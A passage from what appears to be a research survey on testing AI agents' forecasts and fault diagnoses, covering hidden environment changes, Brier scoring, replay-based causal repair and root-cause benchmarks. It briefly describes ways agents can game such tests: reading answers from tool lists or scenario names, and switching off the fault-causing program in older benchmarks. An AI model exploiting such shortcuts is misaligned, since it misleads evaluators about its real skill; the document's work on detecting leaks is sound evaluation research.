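All three runs share every action up to the start of the affected instruction, and the mid run follows the base run until the change is made. So if one run did worse, it was not because the robot had already dropped something or started from an awkward position. The simulator replays the recorded actions from the beginning, because restoring a saved state could leave objects up to a centimetre out of place.

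The pre run separates the difficulty of the changed world from the effect of the change happening partway through a run. With the camera in its usual position, X-VLA, one of the ten robot-control models tested, completed the affected instruction in 82.8% of base runs. It completed the instruction in 49.4% of pre runs, where the camera was shifted from the start, and 63.8% of mid runs, where the camera shifted mid-motion. The shifted view therefore lowered the completion rate by 33.4 percentage points when it was there from the start, but by 14.4 points less when it came mid-motion. Comparing only the base and mid runs would have shown just the net loss of 19 points.

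Averaged over all ten models, changes to what the robot sees reduced performance by 5.4 points less when made mid-motion than at the start (95% interval 4.3 to 6.4). This difference disappeared when Pakdamansavoji returned the arm and the model's memory to their state at the start of the instruction, probably because an arm already near its target has less left to do with a bad view. Timing had no detectable effect for changes to the objects or the robot itself. An agent that always cuts its forecast by the same amount after a given change would sometimes be wrong, because the damage can depend on how far the agent has got.

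The pre run, where the change is in place from the start, could also show why an agent reacts too little. Suppose a wrong database password leaves a 0.3 chance of success whether it is wrong from the start or becomes wrong halfway. If the agent forecasts 0.3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, it can judge the effect of a wrong password but sticks too closely to its earlier forecast. If it forecasts 0.6 in both, it probably underestimates how much a wrong password matters.

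Null runs test whether replaying or interrupting a run can by itself affect the outcome. The simulator replays a run to the point where the change would come, changes nothing, and continues. In Pakdamansavoji's checks, 283 of 293 null runs reproduced the original bit for bit, and 290 had the same outcome on every instruction. The ten that diverged did so after the simulator recalculated which objects were touching, a step that follows every change. When Pakdamansavoji repeated them without that step, all ten matched the originals.

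A language model may reply differently to the same input, so an experimenter usually can't expect null runs to match undisturbed ones bit for bit, but they should at least succeed about as often. In a forecasting test, null runs also show what happens to an agent's confidence when someone asks again and nothing has changed.

### Scoring each forecast on its own branch

To combine these controls with forecasts, the experimenter splits the run in two at the moment of the change:

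1. The agent gives its first forecast, and the experimenter locks it.
2. The experimenter copies the environment and the agent's conversation. One branch continues unchanged, and the other gets the hidden change.
3. The agent works on in both branches until it has had a chance to see the effects of the change, then gives a second forecast in each.
4. The experimenter finishes each branch many times from the point of the second forecast to estimate the chance of success.
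5. The first forecast is scored on the unchanged branch, and each second forecast on its own branch.

The agent must have a chance to notice the change before it makes the second forecast. If it hasn't tried to log in to the database since the password changed, it has no reason to revise its first forecast, so an honest second forecast will be the same.

Suppose the true success rate is 0.8 in the unchanged branch and 0.3 in the changed one, and the agent forecasts 0.8 and then, in the changed branch, 0.6. With $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the forecasts and $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the true rates, the share of the warranted shift that the agent made is

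$$\frac{f_1-f_2}{q_1-q_2} = \frac{0.8-0.6}{0.8-0.3} = 0.4.$$

A value below 1 means the agent adjusted its forecast too little, and a value above 1 means it adjusted too much. A negative value means it adjusted in the wrong direction.

The null branch, where the environment is left unchanged, can alter this result. If the agent's second forecast in that branch is 0.7, its confidence would have fallen by 0.1 without the environment changing. Only the further drop from 0.7 to 0.6 is then a response to the new password, so the agent made just 20% of the warranted shift.

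The share also doesn't measure whether the forecasts are accurate. An agent that goes from 0.95 to 0.45 makes the right shift, but both forecasts are 0.15 too high. One that goes from 0.5 to 0.3 makes only 40% of the shift, but its second forecast is exactly right. Evaluators should therefore report the Brier scores of both forecasts alongside the share.

#### How many repeats it takes

The experimenter has to estimate the true rates. With 20 repeats of each branch, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/20}$, or about 0.10, for the changed branch's rate of 0.3, and about 0.09 for the unchanged branch's rate of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is about 0.14, so the 95% interval for the warranted shift is roughly 0.23 to 0.77. The agent's shift could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 86% of the warranted one. Forty repeats of one task are not enough to distinguish an agent that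 updates too little from one that updates fairly well.

Using many tasks helps, but if an experimenter plots each change in forecast against the measured change in success rate, noise in the measured changes flattens the slope. If the true changes vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.14, an agent that updates perfectly would get a slope of about 0.67 and seem to react too little. Dividing the average change in forecast by the average change in success rate avoids this problem, as long as nearly all the changes make the task harder. Otherwise, increases and decreases in success rate cancel out in the average.

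The slope works better where the warranted change can be calculated instead of estimated. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses it for models that update their beliefs about an opponent in repeated games. For Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, the slope was close to 1 early in the games but later fell below 1, which means the model updated too little. By contrast, larger models in *BayesBench* (2026) could move too far towards extreme forecasts after a series of coin tosses, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also found over-reaction in models that choose experiments. None of these tasks involved a hidden change, so they give little idea of which error to expect after one.

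#### When a partial shift is the right answer

An agent can also be right to make only 40% of the shift. The true rate of 0.3 comes from repeating a branch in which the experimenter knows that the password has changed. The agent sees only login errors. Suppose such errors come from a changed password 40% of the time and otherwise from a brief network fault that leaves the chance of success at 0.8. An honest forecast is then

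$$0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.6.$$

The experimenter can call the agent's forecast of 0.6 an under-reaction only after showing that the evidence clearly pointed to a changed password. One way is to include runs where harmless faults produce the same errors, and score the forecasts over these runs together with the changed-password runs. Another is to wait to ask the agent to forecast again until it has seen something that only a changed password would cause.

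### What an honest update is worth

The Brier score gives a simple value for updating. Suppose the evidence does make the true chance of success $q_2$. Keeping the old forecast $q_1$ has an expected score of $(q_1-q_2)^2 + q_2(1-q_2)$, and an honest new forecast has $q_2(1-q_2)$. The gain is the difference:

$$(q_2-q_1)^2.$$

Over many runs, honest updating improves the expected Brier score by the mean squared change in the true probability. In the changed branch above, keeping the forecast at 0.8 would give an expected score of 0.46, an honest 0.3 would give 0.21, and the agent's 0.6 gives 0.30. The agent moved its forecast only 40% of the way to 0.3 but got 64% of the possible improvement (0.16 of 0.25), because the first part of a correction reduces squared error the most. An agent that updates quite sluggishly can therefore still get a fairly good Brier score after a change.

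This average measures the value of the new evidence only if the first forecast took the possible change into account. Suppose the experimenter alters a random half of the runs. Before anyone knows whether a run will be altered, its chance of success is 0.55, the average of 0.8 and 0.3. An agent that knows about the alterations forecasts 0.55, then moves up or down by 0.25 when it sees whether its run was altered. The gain is 0.25², or 0.0625. This agent's forecasts don't drift predictably, because the rises and falls balance.

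An agent that doesn't know about the alterations first forecasts 0.8. It later stays at 0.8 in half the runs and moves to 0.3 in the others, so its mean squared change is 0.125, twice that of an agent that knows about them. But 0.8 was the wrong forecast for a run that might be altered. Half the apparent gain comes from the evidence, and the other half comes from correcting a first forecast that was about a different set of runs.

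For the same reason, it is unfair to score the first forecast on a secretly changed run. An honest forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.46 there, compared with 0.16 on an unchanged run. A forecast of 0.3 would have had the best expected score, but the agent had no evidence for it. An agent trained on such scores would learn to guess how often experimenters interfere.

Some operators may want forecasts that allow for surprises, because passwords sometimes change during a repair. The experimenter can then tell the agent how often changes occur and score the first forecast on the mixture of changed and unchanged runs. This is fair, but a warned agent will probably look for changes more carefully, so its second forecasts may be better than those of an agent in normal use.

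### Checking the environment before updating

An agent can update only on what it has seen, so a poor second forecast may mean that it never observed the change. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, studied agents that keep a list of beliefs about the world and can use a step to check one, which replaces it with the true value. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in three simulated worlds where things such as locks, routes and the state of tools change during the run.

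The EnvProbe method gives each of the agent's beliefs a priority by adding four numbers: its importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since it was last checked, and the agent's uncertainty about it. The agent checks the belief with the highest priority if its total is above a threshold.

In the tool world, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end when it prioritized its checks, compared with 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals. In the two spatial worlds, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%. The agent's own uncertainty was a poor guide to what needed checking. Leaving it out of the priority raised belief accuracy in the tool world from 43.1% to 48.8%. An agent that hasn't noticed a change has no reason to be unsure, so it can be confident in the beliefs that most need checking. But leaving out uncertainty also lowered task success from 20.5% to 8.2%,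 perhaps because the agent spent too many steps on checks.

According to the abstract, EnvProbe is substantially more accurate than not checking at all, but the published comparisons don't support this. Most compare EnvProbe with regular checks, and the only figure for agents that never checked, 38.7% in the spatial worlds, is higher than EnvProbe's 34.1%. The 38.7% and 34.1% figures may come from different sets of runs, since the same table has two values for checks guided by uncertainty alone (35.2% and 30.3%).

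In the tool world, where the gain in accuracy was largest, none of EnvProbe's checks were recorded as correcting a wrong belief. The same was true of a version that was told which beliefs were wrong and was supposed to check only those, so the measure must be faulty. Song and Cai attribute the zeros to fields that were never filled in. The gain may still be real, but there is no direct evidence that the checks caused it by correcting beliefs.

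AdaExploreBench has better evidence on whether looking is enough, because Wang and colleagues varied how much seven of the models saw. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published results for each model. The recognition score compares the changes implied by a model's two answers with the actual changes.

| Version | Decision quality | Recognition of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides how much to test | 32.7% | 22.6% |
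| Past cases stay in view | 43.0% | 20.7% |
| Agent must test before every batch | 31.2% | 26.1% |

Keeping past cases in view clearly improved the models' decisions but not their recognition of what had changed. Some models tested much less when they could see past cases, and cases from before the change may have misled them. Qwen3.8-27B almost never reran an old test case to see whether the result had changed, and its recognition score fell from 25.9% to 13.9%. When testing was compulsory, recognition rose slightly but decisions did not improve.

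Adding a second branch with the same change could show whether an agent fails to find evidence of the change or fails to update on it. In the first branch, the agent decides what to check before its second forecast. In the second, the experimenter shows it the result of the decisive check, such as a rejected login with the old password. If the agent forecasts 0.6 in the first branch and 0.3 in the second, it can use the evidence but didn't find it. If it forecasts 0.6 in both, more checking won't help because it doesn't update on the evidence.

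## Checking an agent's diagnosis by replaying the run

An agent that lowers its forecast after a login error has noticed that something is wrong, but it may be mistaken about the cause. If it blames the network when someone has changed the password, it will probably waste the rest of the run on the wrong repair. An experimenter can check a diagnosis by planting a fault and seeing whether the agent identifies it, or by acting on the diagnosis and replaying the run to see whether the agent now succeeds.

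### When the label and the repair disagree

Suppose the experimenter has let the web service's certificate expire. The agent blames a memory leak and restarts the server, which happens to trigger a script that renews the certificate. The repair works even though the diagnosis doesn't match the label. Now suppose the disk is full as well. The agent blames the certificate, which matches a label, and renews it, but the service stays down because the disk is still full.

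In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) planted faults in live cloud applications and had four combinations of agent and model submit a diagnosis, then attempt a repair. After a correct diagnosis, the repair worked 68% to 89% of the time, depending on the agent and on whether there were unrelated disturbances. After a wrong diagnosis, it still worked 22% to 62% of the time.

Some of these agents recognized a familiar symptom and applied a standard remedy without understanding the fault. Others saw that the problem persisted and abandoned the diagnosis they had submitted. Clark and colleagues take the lower success rate after wrong diagnoses as a sign that diagnosis helps with repair. It probably does, but some faults are easier both to diagnose and to repair, so the success rate would be lower after wrong diagnoses even if agents ignored their diagnoses.

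An agent can also find the right repair too late. In a case from *SRE-Marathon* (2026), Claude Code identified the affected service but found the right repair only on its third attempt. The fault was due to end on its own two minutes later, which was too soon for the repair to take effect.

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) examined 70 planted faults and found that 26 shared their time window with another planted fault. An agent graded against the label for one fault could find real evidence of the other and still get no credit.

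When an agent fails without a planted fault, researchers usually have people read the record and mark the step where it went wrong. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, had three annotators do this for 536 failed runs, and all three chose the same step in 74% of them. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, matched 67% to 96% of the labels in their tests. In most of their own 596 failures, the agent had simply given up, and replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66.

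### Replaying a run with one action changed

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do without labels. A model, the diagnoser, reads the full record of another agent's run and learns that it failed, but not why. It names one step and the action the agent should have taken there. The experimenters then test this correction:

1. They restore the environment to its state just before that step by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result is the same as before.
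2. They carry out the new action in place of the original one and show the agent the result.
3. The same agent continues alone to the end. They do this five times and record the success rate.
4. They repeat the procedure with the agent's original action, again five times. This is the placebo.
5. They subtract the placebo's success rate from the rate with the correction, and call the difference causal repair.

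The placebo is needed because a language model acts partly at random. A restarted agent may avoid its mistake by luck, and the earlier it restarts, the more chances it has. Suppose two diagnosers examine the same failed repair of the web service, with these invented results:

| Proposed correction | Success with the correction | Success with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
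| Step 5: read the error log | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Step 30: renew the certificate | 60% | 5% | 55 points |

The agent often succeeds from step 5 even without the correction, so most of that 70% is not due to the diagnosis. Without the placebo, the correction would look better.

Luan and colleagues also object that when a repair method reruns a whole task, any success may be luck. Such reruns repaired at most 6.9% of the 536 failures in their study within three attempts. A single targeted change, with everything before it left unchanged, repaired 20.15%.

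ReplayRCA also has to prevent the diagnoser from coaching the agent. If the diagnoser could issue a refund with the reason "remember to read the strike memo", the agent might succeed because of the note. Canale and Soulis therefore delete free-text reasons and summaries from the new action and shorten other text.

### What the replays showed

The 62 failures come from the simulated back office of an online shop, where small models handled late-delivery refunds and product recalls. Canale and Soulis kept only stable failures. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts, and it could recover at most once in five restarts from its first irreversible action. The runs had 66 steps on average, and 13 models diagnosed them. These are the results for six of the models, with the placebo column calculated from the other two rates:

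| Diagnoser | Success with the correction | Success with the placebo | Causal repair (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | 4.5% | 51.3 (40 to 63) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.6% | 5.4% | 45.2 (35 to 55) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 2.6% | 42.9 (33 to 53) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.7% | 6.8% | 42.9 (32 to 54) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.7% | 11.6% | 36.1 (26 to 47) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34.5% | 2.2% | 32.3 (22 to 43) |

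Grok's lead is not reliable, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and at that setting Haiku scored 47.4. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

Taking the placebo into account changed some of the models' ranking. Fable's corrections led to success more often than Opus's, but Fable tended to choose steps from which the agent would have recovered more often anyway. When the experimenters replayed the agent's own action at a random step, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. The placebo rates in the table are lower than that, partly because about 60% of all diagnoses named a step in the last quarter of the run, where the agent seldom recovered by itself.

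In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email, which gave a causal repair of 60 or 80 points. Fable and Haiku had the agent look up an order at step 34, for a repair of 60 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42 and scored −60. The agent never succeeded with the new refund, but it succeeded in three of five continuations with the original one (the placebo). The placebo continuations probably succeeded that often because they gave the agent another chance to write the email.

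If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a diagnoser can repair the run at either step. A label would accept only one of these steps, whereas causal repair gives credit for any correction that works. Canale and Soulis are clear that repairing a run isn't the same as finding the root cause. The diagnosers also wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong, but it didn't count towards the score. A model that is good at the task can therefore score well by working out the right refund, even if it misunderstands why the agent got it wrong.

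To see how the models might have ranked if scored against a label, Canale and Soulis checked how often each one chose the step most popular with the others. Astra came first on this measure but eighth on causal repair, and the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.43. They conclude that agreeing about where a run went wrong is different from being able to repair it, but the evidence is thin because causal-repair rankings from two random halves of the failures correlate at only 0.47 on average.

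The shortcut that Naagarajan and Streif found, always choosing the last step, fails here. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to use it, its causal repair fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

These results come from one simulated environment, and one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. The test also does not measure calibration, since nobody asked the diagnosers how confident they were. A forecast of the success rate after the correction would be easy to add, because the continuations already supply the outcomes.

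### Probabilities over several causes

With planted faults, an agent can spread its probability over several possible causes instead of naming one. The experimenter can score the answer with a Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all the causes:

$$\sum_j (p_j - y_j)^2,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of cause $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the true cause and 0 for the others. This is Brier's original form. The log score works as before.

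Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to an expired certificate on the gateway (the server that receives outside requests), 0.3 to a wrong port number on the gateway, and 0.1 to a wrong database password. The port number is the actual cause. The Brier score is 0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.86, and the log score is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. The diagnosis counts as an error under top-choice accuracy, which depends only on whether the cause the agent rated most likely was the true one.

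It would record the same error for much worse answers:

| Probabilities (certificate, port, password) | Top choice | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | wrong | 0.86 | 1.20 |
| 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | wrong | 0.74 | 1.20 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | wrong | 1.72 | 3.00 |

The first two answers get the same log score because both gave the true cause 0.3. The second gets a better Brier score because it spread the remaining probability more evenly over the wrong causes. An answer of one-third for each cause would have had a Brier score of 0.67 and a log score of 1.10, both better than the scores for the agent's answer of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the agent's probabilities were right, this was bad luck, and its Brier score would average 0.54 over many such cases.

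These scores assume that exactly one cause is true. If the certificate and the password could both be wrong at the same time, the agent should give a separate probability for each, and the two needn't add up to 1. Experimenters who ask only for a list of causes have to decide how to score an incomplete list. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026) counts a list as wrong if it misses one of two causes or includes a healthy component.

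### "Unknown" and half-right answers

"Unknown" can mean that the true cause isn't on the list. To allow for this, the experimenter can add "something else" as a fourth cause and have the agent give it a probability too. A few cases should then have an unlisted cause, or the agent will learn that the option is never right.

An agent may also say "unknown" because it can't choose between the listed causes. If the experimenter leaves these answers out of the average, the agent can improve its score by saying "unknown" in every difficult case. It is better to count these answers as equal probabilities, which gives a Brier score of 0.67 with three causes. An honest forecast has an expected score of $1-\sum_j p_j^2$, which is never above 0.67, so an agent with any evidence has no reason to say "unknown".

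Many diagnoses are only partly right. In the example, the agent mainly suspected the gateway's certificate, but the fault was in another of the gateway's settings. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) scores such answers separately for the fault's location, its type, and both together. Clark and colleagues have another model answer nine yes-or-no questions about each diagnosis, in three equally weighted parts: the fault's location, its details and the extent of the damage. The pass mark is 7/9, so a diagnosis that names the right component but gets all the details wrong fails, with at most 6/9.

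If the agent gives probabilities, partial credit needs no extra judgement. The agent gave the gateway 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the database 0.1. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for the component, compared with 0.86 for the exact cause. An operator can see from the two scores that the agent identified the right component but not the exact cause.

### Tools that give the answer away

A good diagnosis score isn't evidence of diagnostic skill if the test reveals the answer. *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes this problem in its own experiments. Zhu and Chang planted faults in a simulated decision-making agent (not a language model) to compare two methods of finding the faulty component. The exact method searched for the minimum-weight set of components that could explain all the evidence, and the other used a quick approximation. Both gave the same answer in all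 12 cases and found the planted fault in nine.

The two methods agreed because the search had been narrowed to one component before either ran. A diagnostic probe altered a single component, and a rule then checked that same component, which left it as the only suspect. In all nine cases that Zhu and Chang audited, it was the planted fault. After they removed the most obvious shortcut, the probe still revealed the fault in another way in eight of the nine. Once the forced answers were filled in, no case was ambiguous, so the comparison did not show which method was better.

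A language-model agent could get the same help from its list of tools. If it gets a certificate checker only in cases where a certificate has expired, it can name the cause without running anything. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) warns about hints in scenario names, prompts and run metadata. Clark and colleagues note that in two older benchmarks, the agent can find the program that causes the fault and switch it off.

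An experimenter can check for leaks by giving the diagnoser the case name, the prompt and the tool list, but none of the logs or test results. If its answers are still more accurate than guesses based on how often each fault occurs, something other than the evidence is revealing the answer.

### Whether the evidence can separate the faults

The opposite problem is evidence that can't identify the fault. If an expired certificate and a wrong port number are equally likely and produce identical logs, the best answer is a probability of 0.5 for each. No agent can name the right fault more than half the time on average, so a low score would be due to the test rather than the agent.

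*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) compares every faulty run with a matching run without the fault, to confirm that the fault leaves its intended trace. This comparison shows that something is visibly wrong, but not that an agent could tell one fault from another. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) comes closer to testing that, with 108 matched pairs of faults that start in different components but have the same symptom and final outcome. An agent can tell the faults in a pair apart only by using evidence from between the start of the fault and the final outcome. Such pairs can also reveal leaks. If two faults leave identical evidence and an agent still picks the right one 80% of the time, it must be getting the answer from somewhere else.

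Zhu and Chang added a check on whether the evidence is sufficient. Their agent has 24 components and works under three levels of demand, giving 72 combinations. A combination qualifies only if the agent used the component at least 12 times in at least 14 of 15 separate batches of data. The check applies this test first to fault-free runs, then to both the fault-free and the current runs. Fifty-five combinations passed the first stage and 54 passed the second. For the rest, the program reports that the evidence is insufficient. A large fault in a rarely used component may leave almost no evidence. How much the agent had used the affected component predicted detection better than the size of the fault did.

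The test produced no consistent false alarms across 20 components, though with so few components the true rate could be as high as 14%. Zhu and Chang showed that the new procedure can return no diagnosis, but they did not test whether it finds the right component.

### A correct diagnosis and a bad decision

An agent can also identify the problem and then handle it badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tries to separate diagnosis from response, using a simulation in which a model orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden problems can arise, such as port congestion or a failing supplier. Each week the model reads a dashboard of noisy signals, writes down its diagnosis, and places an order. Its decisions can't affect the hidden problems, so every model faces the same ones. Unlike Aggarwal's questions about share prices, this task penalizes any mismatch between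 what the model believes and what it does.

To judge the decisions, Deb and Krishnan built a reference policy that sees the same dashboard as the model. It keeps a probability for every possible state of the six hidden factors and updates them each week with Bayes' rule. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest action from a short menu. At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that always orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores the signs. The skill score is

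$$\frac{\text{cost of the simple rule} - \text{cost of the model}}{\text{cost of the simple rule} - \text{cost of the reference policy}}.$$

In one episode, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Sonnet's skill was therefore 562/2,169 = 0.26.

Another model read the weekly explanations and judged whether they named the real problems. Over 50 episodes, the results were:

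| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay in weeks | Skill | Episodes cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 |

All four models identified most of the problems, usually in the week they began, but Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than a rule that ignores every warning. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed mainly because they acted badly, rather than because they misread the situation.

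In their examples, agents diagnosed a disruption correctly but then did too little or too much about it. Sonnet correctly reported that the port was congested, but it ordered nothing even after its stock had run out, because 104 units were already on the way. Those units were stuck behind the congestion. DeepSeek correctly spotted a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but it fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already in transit and weekly demand was about 20.

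Running out of stock after a correct diagnosis is not in itself a sign of a bad decision. Sonnet ran out in 34% of the problem weeks it diagnosed correctly and 19% of those it missed. The other models showed the same pattern, probably because the worst weeks are the easiest to notice and the hardest to get through without running out.

The table does not fully separate errors in reading the situation from errors in acting on it. A model gets credit for naming a problem but loses nothing for a false alarm, so one that named all six problems every week would score 100% with no delay. The score also gives little information about how bad the model thinks a problem is or how long it expects the problem to last. The reference policy is given the exact chance that congestion will continue for another week, while the models get only a verbal description. Deb and Krishnan disclose this difference,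 but it means that some errors they count as bad decisions may come from wrong beliefs. For example, DeepSeek may have over-ordered because it expected the canal to stay closed for months.

The experimenter could also ask the model each week how likely each problem is and how long it will last, then compare the answers with the reference policy's probabilities. Another test is to run the reference policy's planner on the model's probabilities. If costs fell close to the reference policy's, the model's beliefs were good enough and its decisions were at fault. If costs stayed high, the model had misjudged the situation, even though it named the right problem.
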